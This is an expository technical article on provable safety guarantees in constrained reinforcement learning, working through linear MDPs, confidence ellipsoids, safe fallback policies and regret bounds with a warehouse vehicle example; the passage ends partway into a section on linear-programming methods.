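# Provable safety guarantees in reinforcement learning with linear function classes and with neural networks

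## What a safety guarantee in reinforcement learning promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and observing what follows. A bad action on a road or in a power plant can injure people or wreck equipment, so research on safe reinforcement learning adds limits that the agent has to respect. Part of that research consists of theorems showing that the agent stays within these limits if certain assumptions hold, in some cases from the first action of its training. Most of the theorems assume a narrow mathematical kind of environment, typically one that is linear in features the designer knows in advance. Most agents trained in practice use neural networks, and the proofs do not apply to them as they stand.

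### A vehicle with a budget

Suppose a small vehicle must cross a warehouse floor to a goal without hitting obstacles. At each step it is in a *state* (its position, heading and speed) and takes an *action* (a steering angle and a push on the motor or the brake). A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one drive of a fixed number of steps, say H = 50, after which someone carries the vehicle back to the start. Every action brings a *reward*, a number that measures progress towards the goal, and a *cost*, a separate number that measures danger. Here the cost is 1 in any step where the vehicle touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise.

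The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the expected total reward from state s to the end of the episode if the vehicle follows that policy. "Expected" means averaged over the randomness in both the surroundings and the policy's choices. The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the same total when the vehicle first takes action a and then follows the policy. Value functions for costs are defined the same way. R(π) denotes the expected total reward of a whole episode under policy π, and C(π) denotes the expected total cost.

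The standard formal problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. The task is to

maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. With d = 0.1 the vehicle may spend, on average, one step in contact with an obstacle per ten drives. Papers vary the details. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, define the cost over an endless drive in which each later step counts a little less. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, replace the cost by a utility that must stay above a threshold.

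When a penalty for collisions is simply subtracted from the reward, the outcome depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a contact is 5 points and a shortcut that scrapes a shelf gains 6, the best policy scrapes the shelf. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that methods that treat safety as one more objective to weigh against the others do not in general guarantee safety.

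When a budget limits only the average cost, the best policy of a CMDP may have to be random, as Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) stress in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Suppose that a short route between the shelves earns 10 and causes 0.2 contact steps per drive, while a detour earns 6 and causes none. Under a budget of 0.1, a policy that always picks the same route must take the detour. A policy that tosses a fair coin at the start of each drive earns 8 on average and causes an average of exactly 0.1 contact steps. It satisfies the constraint, even though on half its drives the vehicle takes a route that would exceed the budget if taken every time.

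### Four parts of a guarantee

A claim that an agent is provably safe is incomplete unless it specifies which quantity stays below a limit, when, with what probability and under which assumptions.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) collects seven forms of constraint from the literature. Some cap the expected total cost, as the CMDP above does. Others cap the probability of entering an unsafe state at any time in the episode, or require the total cost to stay within its limit with probability one. The strictest forms require the cost of every step to stay within its limit with probability one. Most theorems in the linear theory concern one of two types. A *per-step constraint* (many papers write "instantaneous") is a limit that every action must respect. An *episode-wise constraint* is a limit on the expected total cost of an episode,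 and the policy used in every episode must respect it. Per-step limits can be needlessly strict. In an example from Kitamura and colleagues, a drone can tolerate a short burst of high energy use but not an empty battery.

A policy can satisfy an episode-wise constraint and still cause accidents. The probability that the vehicle touches an obstacle at least once in a drive is at most the expected number of steps in contact, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate two of their formulations. A budget of 0.1 expected contact steps per drive therefore keeps the probability of a collision at or below 10% per drive. A learner whose every policy meets this constraint may still collide in 100,000 of a million drives. The phrase "zero constraint violation", which appears in many abstracts, refers to the expected costs of policies, so collisions can still occur.

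One weakness of per-step limits is that a state can satisfy them even when the policy will violate them later. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy the constraints now from states from which the policy will continue to satisfy them. For example, a vehicle at full speed half a metre from a shelf satisfies a limit on contact, but it will collide if its policy brakes too late.

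It matters just as much whether a guarantee holds throughout training or only at the end. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) proves that, with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of its update rule converges to zero cost and to the highest reward among zero-cost policies. The theorem does not limit the number of crashes before convergence. The version used in practice approximates the idealised rule with gradients, and its high safety on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks, was measured rather than proved. Safety at the end of training may be enough for a vehicle that trains in a simulator, but it is not enough for one that learns on the warehouse floor.

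Probability enters twice. The cost C(π) already averages over the chance events of a drive. On top of that, the learner works from random data, and the data may mislead it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, write their promise as

Probability( C(πₖ) ≤ d for every k = 1, …, K ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where πₖ is the policy in episode k and K is the number of episodes. With δ = 0.05, about one training run in twenty may fail, and the theorem places no limit on how badly. Note that the 95% covers the whole run. A promise of 95% for each episode separately would tolerate 50,000 unsafe policies in a million episodes. Fortunately a small δ is cheap, because it enters the learner's error bands only through a logarithm. For a coarse warehouse grid with 100 states, 5 actions, 50 steps and a million episodes, the formula of Liu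 and colleagues gives bands only about 6% wider when δ shrinks from 0.05 to 0.0005.

The assumptions usually decide whether a theorem applies to a real machine. Wendl and colleagues prove that their algorithm, SOOPER, keeps the expected discounted cost within budget in every episode with probability 1 − δ. The proof assumes the following:

- The noise in the vehicle's motion is Gaussian.
- The dynamics, the reward and the cost change no faster than known rates.
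- The dynamics belong to a class of functions whose complexity, measured by a kernel (a function that rates the similarity of inputs), stays below a known bound.
- A safe policy is available from the start.
- The learned model is calibrated, which means that its error bands contain the true dynamics at every state and action with the stated probability.

The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, but the experiments use a neural network, whose calibration has to be estimated and corrected after training.

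### Regret, violation and the square root of K

Two running totals measure how well a learner does during training. Let π⋆ be the best policy that satisfies the constraint. Then

Regret(K) = Σₖ [ R(π⋆) − R(πₖ) ],

Violation(K) = Σₖ [ C(πₖ) − d ]₊,

where both sums run over the episodes k = 1, …, K, and [x]₊ is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Regret is the reward lost through not knowing the best safe policy in advance. If it grows more slowly than K, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

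The plus sign prevents safe episodes from offsetting unsafe ones. Efroni and colleagues bound the violation with the plus sign for their methods based on linear programming, but for their methods based on a penalty for violations they could bound only the plain sum of C(πₖ) − d, which allows offsetting. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and a vehicle's policies alternate between an expected cost of 0.2 and a cost of 0. After a million episodes the plain sum is zero, while the sum of positive parts is 50,000. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, observe that such oscillation occurs in practice and is not just an artefact of the proofs. When it occurs, the theorem covers only the final mixture, a policy drawn at random from all the policies of the run. Because careful driving today does not undo yesterday's crash, they count only the positive parts,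 a measure they call strong regret. They proved that an efficient method that adjusts the penalty can keep strong regret sublinear when the number of states is finite. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) then established a regret bound of order √K for policy optimisation.

A bound of order √K on total violation over K episodes can still allow many unsafe episodes, even though the average violation per episode tends to zero. With all constants set to one, the bound for a million episodes is √1,000,000 = 1,000 units of violation, or 0.001 per episode. If each unsafe policy exceeds the budget by 0.1, the bound allows 10,000 unsafe episodes. If the excess is 0.01, it allows 100,000, a tenth of the training run. The bound does not restrict when these episodes occur.

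Real constants are much larger than one. Liu and colleagues restate the violation bound of Efroni and colleagues as H²√(S³AK) for S states and A actions, up to constants and logarithms. On the 100-state grid, that is about 5.6 billion units after a million episodes, but the vehicle could accumulate at most 50 million, even if it scraped along a shelf in every step of every drive. Even with the hidden factors set to one, the bound drops below this maximum only after about 12.5 billion episodes. Upper bounds of this sort are often loose, and the algorithm may behave far better than the theorem guarantees, but the evidence for that would come from measuring its behaviour, not from the theorem.

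Liu and colleagues showed that, with finite numbers of states and actions, an algorithm can also keep violation at exactly zero with high probability while its regret stays of order √K. Such strictness seems to reduce reward. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) constructs two single-state problems such that any algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √K on one must have regret of at least order √K/ρ on the other. Here ρ measures how far inside the constraints a policy can stay, so this lower bound rises as the room for safe behaviour narrows. It is somewhat unclear how general this result is, since a year later Kitamura and colleagues still listed as open whether safe algorithms can remove the corresponding factor from their regret.

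### Which object is linear

A learning system may contain a value function, a policy, and a dynamics model, which predicts the next state. Assuming that one of these belongs to a certain class of functions does not necessarily restrict the others, so calling a method "linear" or "neural" is ambiguous unless the component is named.

In the linear theory the restriction falls on the environment. A linear MDP is one whose transition probabilities and rewards (and, in the safe version, costs) are linear in a known feature vector φ(s, a). Jin, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, warn that this is not the same as assuming a linear policy. They prove that in such an environment the action-value function of every policy has the form

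Q(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), w⟩,

the inner product of the features with a weight vector w that depends on the policy. "Every policy" includes one that a neural network computes. If the warehouse really were a linear MDP, a vehicle steered by a deep network would still have linear action values.

The linear theory usually produces nonlinear policies. The agent of Jin and colleagues takes the action with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for uncertainty, so its choice switches abruptly when one action's total overtakes another's. Kitamura and colleagues use a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(score/κ). With scores of 1 for left and 0 for right, the vehicle turns left 73% of the time at κ = 1 and 99.995% of the time at κ = 0.1. Earlier proofs for per-step limits could represent a known safe action as a vector and use the vector's geometry. An episode-wise limit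 applies to whole policies, and a softmax policy is not a single vector, so Kitamura and colleagues needed a different argument.

A comparison between a "linear" algorithm with a theorem and a "neural" one without should therefore start with what the theorem restricts. Wendl and colleagues' safety theorem for SOOPER restricts the dynamics but doesn't require the learned policy to be linear, so the policy can be a neural network. The gap between their proof and their experiments arises because the experiments use a neural network to model the dynamics, and the theorem holds only if that model's error bands are correct.

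### Why safety from the first action needs prior knowledge

Suppose the vehicle is at a junction with no data and a shelf on one side, beyond the range of its sensors. The shelf could be on the left or the right. Any algorithm chooses its first action with the same probabilities in both cases, because it has no information that distinguishes them. If the vehicle must turn left or right, it therefore turns toward the shelf with probability at least one half in at least one of the two cases. Allowing it to stop would solve the problem, but only because the designer knows that stopping is safe.

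Researchers usually supply such knowledge as a *safe fallback policy*, whose expected cost is below the budget by at least a *safety margin* ξ: C(fallback) ≤ d − ξ. For per-step limits, a single safe action can serve the same purpose. In autonomous driving, Li and colleagues suggest using a conservative rule-based controller as the fallback, one that prioritizes collision avoidance and enforces strict speed limits.

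The guarantee depends on what the learner knows about a safe policy, as well as on whether one exists. Li and colleagues separate three cases. If the learner knows a strictly safe policy and its costs, every policy it executes can be safe with high probability. If it knows the policy but not the costs, it can estimate them conservatively and keep the same guarantee. If it knows neither, it must first search for a safe policy and will violate the safety constraint along the way, but the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. Liu and colleagues found the same divide between zero and bounded violation. Their bounded guarantee is weaker than it looks because they sum over episodes before taking the positive part, so safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones.

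The margin allows the vehicle to move beyond its fallback. Algorithms of this family accept a policy only if a pessimistic estimate of its cost, the worst the data permit, lies within the budget. Early on, with little data, the estimates are high and possibly no policy passes. The vehicle then drives the fallback and collects data that bring the estimates down. With a budget of 0.1 and a fallback cost of 0.04, the vehicle uses the fallback under the rule of Liu and colleagues until the fallback's pessimistic cost estimate drops below 0.07, halfway between the two. Below that level at least one policy is certain to pass, and the learner picks the passing policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a set of prior policies that are safe by a margin and proves that, with high probability, every episode then has at least one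 acceptable policy.

A fallback whose cost was exactly at the budget would give no such assurance, because its pessimistic cost estimate would stay above the budget. A budget of zero causes the same problem. If the cost counts contacts, no policy can stay strictly below zero, so proofs that need a margin do not apply. A designer can avoid this by also assigning a cost to being close to obstacles, so that the limit is reached before contact. A thin margin also loosens the regret bound of Liu and colleagues, whose leading term doubles when the margin halves.

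The guarantee depends on the fallback being as safe as its designer believes. Wendl and colleagues obtain their fallback from previously recorded data or a simulator, and they require it to satisfy the constraint under every model of the dynamics consistent with prior knowledge. If the warehouse floor is more slippery than any of those models allow, the theorem's premise is false and the theorem does not apply, even to the first drive.

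## How a linear model yields a proof that no unsafe action is taken

The learner can start from a safe fallback, but to improve on it, it must infer that another action is safe before trying it. With a linear model, the learner can make this inference by ordinary regression. The argument is simplest for a per-step constraint with limit τ.

### The linear MDP

In a linear MDP, the feature vector φ(s, a) describes each pair of state and action by d numbers. (From here on d counts features and no longer stands for the budget.) At every step h of the episode,

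P_h(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h(s′)⟩,

r_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩,

c_h(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), γ_h⟩,

where P_h is the probability of the next state s′, r_h the reward and c_h the cost. The learner knows φ but not the weight vectors θ_h and γ_h, nor μ_h, which attaches d numbers to each possible next state. By convention feature vectors have length at most 1 and weight vectors length at most √d.

Jin and colleagues give two examples of linear MDPs. In the first example, the features are non-negative and sum to one, so the next state comes from a mixture of d fixed distributions, which can have any shape. A vehicle with φ = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) moves according to the first distribution with probability 0.7, the second with 0.2 and the third with 0.1. In the second example, each state-action pair has its own feature. Every finite problem is a linear MDP with these features, but the warehouse grid with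 100 states and 5 actions needs 500 of them, and data about one pair provide no information about the others. The assumption therefore helps only when a few features describe many situations.

The equations also explain why every policy has linear action values. The value of an action is its reward plus the average value of the next state, so

Q(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h + Σ V(s′) μ_h(s′)⟩,

where the sum runs over next states and only V depends on the policy. Jin and colleagues concede that requiring linear transitions could be a strong demand in practice. For per-step safety, though, only the equation for the cost matters. The equations for rewards and transitions enter when the learner tries to earn reward within the limit.

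### From cost readings to an error band

Suppose the vehicle makes one decision per episode and each action has two features. Roughly, the first measures how far the action follows the middle of the aisle, the second how sharply it cuts towards the shelves. The cost is a noisy proximity reading, and the limit is τ = 0.5. The designer knows that the action (1, 0) is safe, with a cost of 0.1, and the vehicle has played it 99 times. (A problem with one decision per episode is called a linear bandit. With two or more steps, the features of a linear MDP must all lie on one hyperplane, because probabilities sum to one, and the vectors in this example do not.)

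After t plays with feature vectors φ₁, …, φ_t and cost readings z₁, …, z_t, *ridge regression* chooses the weights γ that minimise

Σ (z_j − ⟨φ_j, γ⟩)² + λ‖γ‖².

The regulariser λ > 0 pulls the weights towards zero and makes the solution unique even when there are hardly any data. The solution has a closed form:

γ̂ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ_j z_j, with Λ = λI + Σ φ_j φ_jᵀ.

The matrix Λ records how often and how strongly the learner has tried each direction in feature space. With λ = 1, the 99 plays of (1, 0) give a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The learner therefore has a lot of data on the first weight and none on the second, which is constrained only by the regulariser.

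An estimate alone certifies nothing; the proof needs a set that contains the true weights γ⋆. Substituting the readings into the closed form gives the error

γ̂ − γ⋆ = Λ⁻¹ ( Σ φ_j ε_j − λγ⋆ ),

where ε_j is the noise in reading j. One part of the error comes from noise and the other from the pull towards zero. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, bound both. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all t at once,

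‖γ̂ − γ⋆‖_Λ ≤ β, where β = R √( d log((1 + t/λ)/δ) ) + √λ S.

Here ‖x‖_Λ is the square root of xᵀΛx, the noise must have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R, and S bounds the length of γ⋆. Geometrically, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around the estimate. The example uses β = 2, which is close to the formula's values of 1.97 after 99 plays and 2.10 after 799 when R = 0.25, S = 1 and δ = 0.05. After the 99 safe plays, the ellipsoid extends 0.2 either side of the estimate along the first weight and 2 along the second.

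Textbook confidence intervals don't apply here because they assume the inputs were fixed in advance, whereas this learner's choice of each action depends on earlier noise. The learner also prefers actions whose costs look low, and some of those look low by luck. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that several earlier papers overlooked this dependence. Their own proof uses a martingale inequality, which only requires the noise to average zero given everything that happened before, so the ellipsoid stays valid however the learner chooses its actions.

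The ellipsoid turns into an error band for any action, tried or untried. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|⟨φ, γ̂⟩ − ⟨φ, γ⋆⟩| ≤ β w(φ), with w(φ) = √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ ).

The number w(φ) is the *width* of the action. Jin and colleagues read 1/w² as the effective number of times the learner has sampled in the direction φ. For the safe action this gives 100. The action (0.8, 0.6), which cuts hard towards the shelves, has

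w = √(0.64/100 + 0.36/1) ≈ 0.605,

or fewer than three effective samples. The gentler action (0.99, 0.14) has a width of about 0.17 and 34 effective samples, although the vehicle has never played it either. Most of it consists of driving the vehicle already understands.

### Certifying an action before trying it

The *pessimistic safe set* contains the actions that are safe under every weight vector in the ellipsoid:

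{ a : ⟨φ(s, a), γ̂⟩ + β w(φ(s, a)) ≤ τ }.

If the ellipsoid contains γ⋆, the true cost of an action in this set is at most the left-hand side, and therefore at most τ. This completes the safety proof, which applies to early and late decisions alike because it doesn't rely on limits or large numbers of episodes.

Suppose the estimated costs of all actions stay near 0.1. The highest plausible cost of (0.8, 0.6) is then about 0.1 + 2 × 0.605 = 1.31, far above the limit, so the vehicle may not try it. For (0.99, 0.14) the sum is about 0.44, so the vehicle may. Suppose it now plays (0.99, 0.14) 500 times. Each play adds 0.14² = 0.0196 to the entry of Λ for the second feature, a total of 9.8. A single play of (0.8, 0.6) would have added 0.36, so the 500 gentle plays contribute as much to that entry as 27 plays of the forbidden action would have done. The data matrix becomes

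Λ = [ 590.05, 69.3 ; 69.3, 10.8 ],

and the width of (0.8, 0.6) falls to about 0.31. This is how safe data certify untried actions: the same unknown weight enters the costs of both, and the vehicle can measure it where its effect is small.

At a width of 0.31, however, the band is still 0.62 and (0.8, 0.6) remains forbidden. Repeating (0.99, 0.14) would not help, because the width would never fall below 0.28. That action only provides information about the combination 0.99γ₁ + 0.14γ₂, in which opposite errors in the two weights can cancel. The vehicle therefore has to move outwards in stages. The action (0.9, 0.3), halfway between (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), can now be certified, and playing it 200 times is enough to certify (0.8, 0.6).

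| Action | After 99 plays of (1, 0) | After 500 more, of (0.99, 0.14) | After 200 more, of (0.9, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.10 → 0.30 | 0.08 → 0.27 | 0.07 → 0.23 |
| (0.99, 0.14) | 0.17 → 0.44 | 0.04 → 0.19 | 0.04 → 0.17 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.31 → 0.73 | 0.12 → 0.35 | 0.06 → 0.22 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.61 → 1.31 | 0.31 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.43 |

Each cell gives the width and then the highest plausible cost, for an estimated cost of 0.1 and a band multiplier of 2. The vehicle may take an action once that action's highest plausible cost is 0.5 or less.

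Without intermediate actions, the vehicle could never move beyond the safe action. If its only options were (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), playing (1, 0) a million times would still leave the width of (0.8, 0.6) at 0.6. The usual remedy is to assume that the features available in each state are *star-convex* around the safe action, meaning that every point on the line segment between the safe action's feature vector and that of any available action is also available.

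### Why the widths shrink

A learner that always played (1, 0) would be safe but useless. To earn reward, the learner applies the same regression to rewards, but counts the error band in an action's favor rather than against it. Among the certified actions, it plays the one with the highest optimistic value, which is the estimated reward plus a bonus proportional to the width. The action can fall far short of this value only if its width was large, and playing it reduces the width. When no constraint interferes, each decision has regret at most 2βw, where w is the width of the action played, so the total regret is at most 2β times the sum of the widths.

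The *elliptical potential lemma* bounds that sum. Playing an action of width w multiplies the determinant of Λ by exactly 1 + w². In the example the determinant is 100 after the 99 safe plays, and the first play of (0.99, 0.14), whose squared width is 0.0294, raises it to 102.94. The determinant cannot keep growing at a steady rate of 3% per play, since the entries of Λ grow only in proportion to the number of plays. By the 500th play of (0.99, 0.14) it stands at about 1,570, and the width of the action has dropped from 0.17 to 0.04. In general, for features of length at most 1 and λ ≥ 1,

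Σ w² ≤ 2 log( det Λ_end / det Λ_start ) ≤ 2d log(1 + K/(dλ)),

and a further use of Cauchy–Schwarz gives

Σ w ≤ √( 2dK log(1 + K/(dλ)) )

over K plays. For two features and λ = 1, the average width is at most 0.058 over 10,000 plays and 0.0072 over a million. This is the source of the √K in the regret bounds.

The lemma limits the average width, so individual widths can still be large late in a run. *A Unified Confidence Sequence for Generalized Linear Models, with Applications to Bandits* (2024) gives a counting version, in which the number of plays whose width exceeds any fixed threshold has a bound that does not grow with the length of the run. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) constructs sequences for which the original lemma is tight even with a single feature, so this style of analysis cannot remove every logarithm. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret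 in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) extends the lemma by proving a version that tracks the starting matrix and allows it to be almost zero.

In an episode of several steps, the learner must also estimate what follows an action. Jin and colleagues' algorithm LSVI-UCB (least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds) works backwards from the last step and regresses the reward plus the estimated value of the next state on the features. It therefore estimates an action's future value as a weighted sum of the values of next states seen after other states and actions, which is valid because the transitions are linear in the features. The algorithm estimates only the average next-state value under each value function it uses, without learning the full distribution of next states.

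### SLUCB-QVI

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) combines these parts into SLUCB-QVI (Safe Linear Upper Confidence Bound Q/V Iteration), an algorithm for linear MDPs with a per-step limit. In each episode, the algorithm works backwards through the steps to compute a pessimistic safe set and optimistic action values. It then acts from the first step onwards, taking the certified action with the highest optimistic value at each state.

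The algorithm needs a known safe action a₀(s) in every state, with a known cost τ₀ strictly below τ. If the designer knows the action but not its cost, the learner can first estimate the cost by playing the action between 16 log(K)/(τ − τ₀)² and 64 log(K)/(τ − τ₀)² times. For a margin τ − τ₀ of 0.4 and K = 10,000 episodes, that is roughly 900 to 3,700 plays for each state and step. In a large warehouse, the vehicle rarely sees the same state twice, so the designer should know the cost in advance.

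Knowing the cost of the safe action a₀(s) also lets SLUCB-QVI certify more actions. Because the cost is linear, the cost of a₀(s) determines the cost of every multiple of its feature vector. SLUCB-QVI therefore splits each feature vector into a part along that of the safe action and a part orthogonal to it, takes the cost of the first part as known, and runs the regression only in the orthogonal subspace. In the example, the known part of (0.8, 0.6) costs 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and only the second weight is uncertain. After the 500 gentle plays, the orthogonal width is 0.6/√10.8 ≈ 0.18 and the band is 0.37. With an estimated total cost near 0.1, the highest plausible cost is about 0.47, so SLUCB-QVI certifies (0.8, 0.6) while the plain band, at 0.72, still rules it out. The projection also ensures that the safe set is never empty, because the safe action has no orthogonal part, hence no error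 band, and so belongs to the set from the first episode onwards.

Optimism now needs repair. The usual argument requires the optimistic value of the learner's choice to be at least the true value of the best safe action, but that action may not be certified yet. Let g = τ − τ₀ be the margin, M the cost band of the best safe action, and Q⋆ its true value. Consider the straight line from the safe action to the best one. The highest plausible cost rises evenly along it, from τ₀ to at most τ + 2M, so the learner can certify at least a fraction

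α ≥ g/(g + 2M)

of the way. With M = 1.2, as for (0.8, 0.6) before any exploration, and g = 0.4, this is one seventh. Star-convexity guarantees that an action exists at that point. If SLUCB-QVI multiplies the usual bonus by a factor κ, the optimistic value there is at least α(Q⋆ + (κ − 1)M), because rewards are never negative. This reaches Q⋆ when κ − 1 ≥ 2Q⋆/g. Since Q⋆ is at most H, the number of steps, it suffices to set

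κ = 2H/(τ − τ₀) + 1.

The regret theorem then holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With T = KH decisions in total and κ taken at the state and step with the thinnest margin,

Regret(K) ≤ 2H √( T log(dT/δ) ) + (1 + κ) β √( 2dHT log(1 + K/(dλ)) ).

The multiplier β is larger here than in the bandit example. It is the maximum of the ellipsoid's radius and a term of order dH, which covers errors in the estimated future values. Amani and colleagues give the bound as κ√(d³H³T) up to logarithms, which is κ times the bound of LSVI-UCB. They call κ a constant that characterises the safety constraints, but it grows with the length of the episode. With a margin of 0.4, κ is 6 for a single decision and 251 for a drive of 50 steps. For the problem without safety constraints, *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (2022) has since improved the regret to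 order d√(H³K), which matches the known lower bound up to logarithms.

A variant for random policies, RSLUCB-QVI, keeps the cost of each step, averaged over the policy's random choice of action, below τ. It does not need star-convexity, because the learner can introduce a new action by choosing it with a small probability. This guarantee is weaker, since the cost of the action drawn may exceed τ.

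### What the simulations showed

Amani and colleagues tested SLUCB-QVI on synthetic problems with 5 features, 3 steps, 10,000 episodes and a cost limit of 0.5, and averaged the results over 20 runs. SLUCB-QVI never violated the constraint. LSVI-UCB collected more reward than SLUCB-QVI when it was given the true costs. A second version of LSVI-UCB, which was not given the costs and maximised the reward minus a multiple of the cost, violated the constraint. Larger multiples reduced both its violations and its reward.

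These runs illustrate the theorem more than they test it, because the synthetic environments satisfy the linear assumption by construction and the implementation treats β as a tuning parameter instead of computing it from the theorem. The regret bound is also too loose to explain the results. For the experiment's settings, it exceeds 85,000 even with the smaller of the two expressions for β, while the reward available over the whole run is at most 30,000. The safety part of the theorem is not loose in this way, because it bounds violations at zero for a run of any length.

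The researchers tested RSLUCB-QVI on Frozen Lake, a standard toy problem in which an agent crosses a slippery 10 × 10 grid and avoids dangerous squares. The safety constraint limited the probability of landing on a dangerous square to 0.1 per step, and the researchers supplied a safe action for every square. Success rates were fairly comparable to those of CISR, a method in which a teacher intervenes to prevent unsafe actions, although CISR had episodes of 10,000 steps and RSLUCB-QVI only 1,000. Here too, the researchers solved for features that made the environment linear.

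### An error in the regret proof

In *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found a mistake in how the regret proof for SLUCB-QVI treats future values. The value function used in the learner's regression depends on the same data as the regression, so the noise bound for a fixed function does not apply. Jin and colleagues had solved this problem by proving a bound that holds for a class of value functions at once. That bound depends on the *covering number* of the class, which is the number of functions needed to approximate every member to a given accuracy. In their setting, the value is a maximum over a fixed set of actions, so two similar action-value functions give similar values. But SLUCB-QVI takes the maximum over the estimated safe set, so a tiny change in the cost estimate can remove the best action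 from the set and make the value jump.

Roknilamouki and colleagues repaired the proof for star-convex features. If the cost estimate shifts a little, the learner loses at most a short stretch at the end of each line, and a nearly identical action remains. They shift the cost of the safe action to zero, so τ is now the margin, and the corrected bound contains an additional factor of √log(1/τ). This factor is small, about 2.1 for a margin of 0.01. The zero-violation guarantee depends only on the ellipsoid for the costs, so the faulty step did not affect it.

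Without star-convexity, the covering number can grow with the number of states. Roknilamouki and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example with a gap in the set of actions, in which the covering number is at least the number of states. Such gaps occur naturally in driving. For example, a car merging into traffic can go slowly and wait, or accelerate and go first, but the speeds in between lead to a collision. Their algorithm NCS-LSVI handles some of these cases by first playing random actions very close to the safe one, until the safe set no longer jumps. It works only if there is a small region of available actions around the safe action and there are unbroken stretches of actions near the cost limit, but there can be gaps elsewhere.

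In a simulated merging task, NCS-LSVI never violated its constraint, and its regret grew sublinearly after 2,000 episodes of cautious exploration. However, the constraint it learned was to stay in its lane. A separately trained module prevented collisions by removing dangerous actions from the available actions, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that module.

### The properties the proof used

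The designer fixes the features φ before training. Λ adds up data across all episodes, which makes sense only if the same action in the same state always has the same feature vector. A neural network, by contrast, usually learns its features during training.

The guarantee can fail if the cost is not exactly linear in the features. Suppose the action (0.8, 0.6) has a true cost of 0.7 because it grazes a shelf that the two features don't describe, while all other actions cost about 0.1, as before. The data from (1, 0), (0.99, 0.14) and (0.9, 0.3) would fit a linear function perfectly. The learner would calculate a highest plausible cost of 0.43 for (0.8, 0.6), certify the action as safe, and violate the limit the first time it took it. More data from the other actions would only narrow the band around the wrong value.

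Because the estimate γ̂ has a closed form, the proof can write the error γ̂ − γ⋆ as a noise term plus a shrinkage term and bound it. This requires the exact minimiser of the regression problem, a known bound on the noise, and a known bound S on the length of the true weights γ⋆. If S is too small, the ellipsoid may not contain γ⋆, and the guarantee no longer holds.

**A finite dimension d.** The ellipsoid's radius depends on the number of features through √d, and the bound in the potential lemma depends on it through d log K. When d is as large as the number of plays K, every play can be in a direction that the learner has never tried. With λ = 1, the lemma then bounds the total width by about 1.18K, which is uninformative because the total over K plays can never exceed K. The safe set would still contain only safe actions, but the theory would no longer guarantee that it grows.

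## Limits on the cost of a whole episode with linear models

To certify the action (0.8, 0.6), the learner had to bound only the cost of that action. An episode-wise limit applies to a policy, whose expected cost also depends on where its actions take the vehicle. Suppose that in every step the vehicle has a 1% chance of getting wedged against a shelf, where it stays in contact until the drive ends. A learned model that omits this 1% chance but is otherwise perfect predicts no contact. The true expected cost of a 50-step drive is about 10.5 contact steps, 105 times a budget of 0.1. The learner therefore needs error bands for its predictions of the next state and must add them up along the whole drive.

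The learner also has far more candidates to check, because they are whole policies rather than single actions. In a state with five actions, it can check each action in turn. The warehouse grid with 100 states and 50 steps has 5⁵⁰⁰⁰ policies, even counting only deterministic ones.

Kitamura and colleagues note that a per-step limit is formally a special case of a limit on the whole episode. If every unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is zero, a policy within the budget never takes an unsafe step. But a budget of zero leaves no safety margin, so the theorems in this section do not cover that case.

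### Linear programs for small state spaces

Liu and colleagues solved the problem for finite state spaces with an algorithm named OptPess-LP, which starts from a known fallback policy. It estimates transition probabilities, rewards and costs by counting. To the estimated cost of each action in each state, it adds a surcharge of

(1 + HS) √(Z/N),

where S is the number of states, N counts how often the learner has taken the action in that state at that step of the drive, and Z is a logarithmic factor. The 1 covers noise in the cost readings. The much larger HS covers errors in the transition probabilities, which the algorithm converts into extra cost at the place where they arise. The learner can then evaluate any policy as if the estimated transitions were correct, and with high probability the result is still an upper bound on the true cost.

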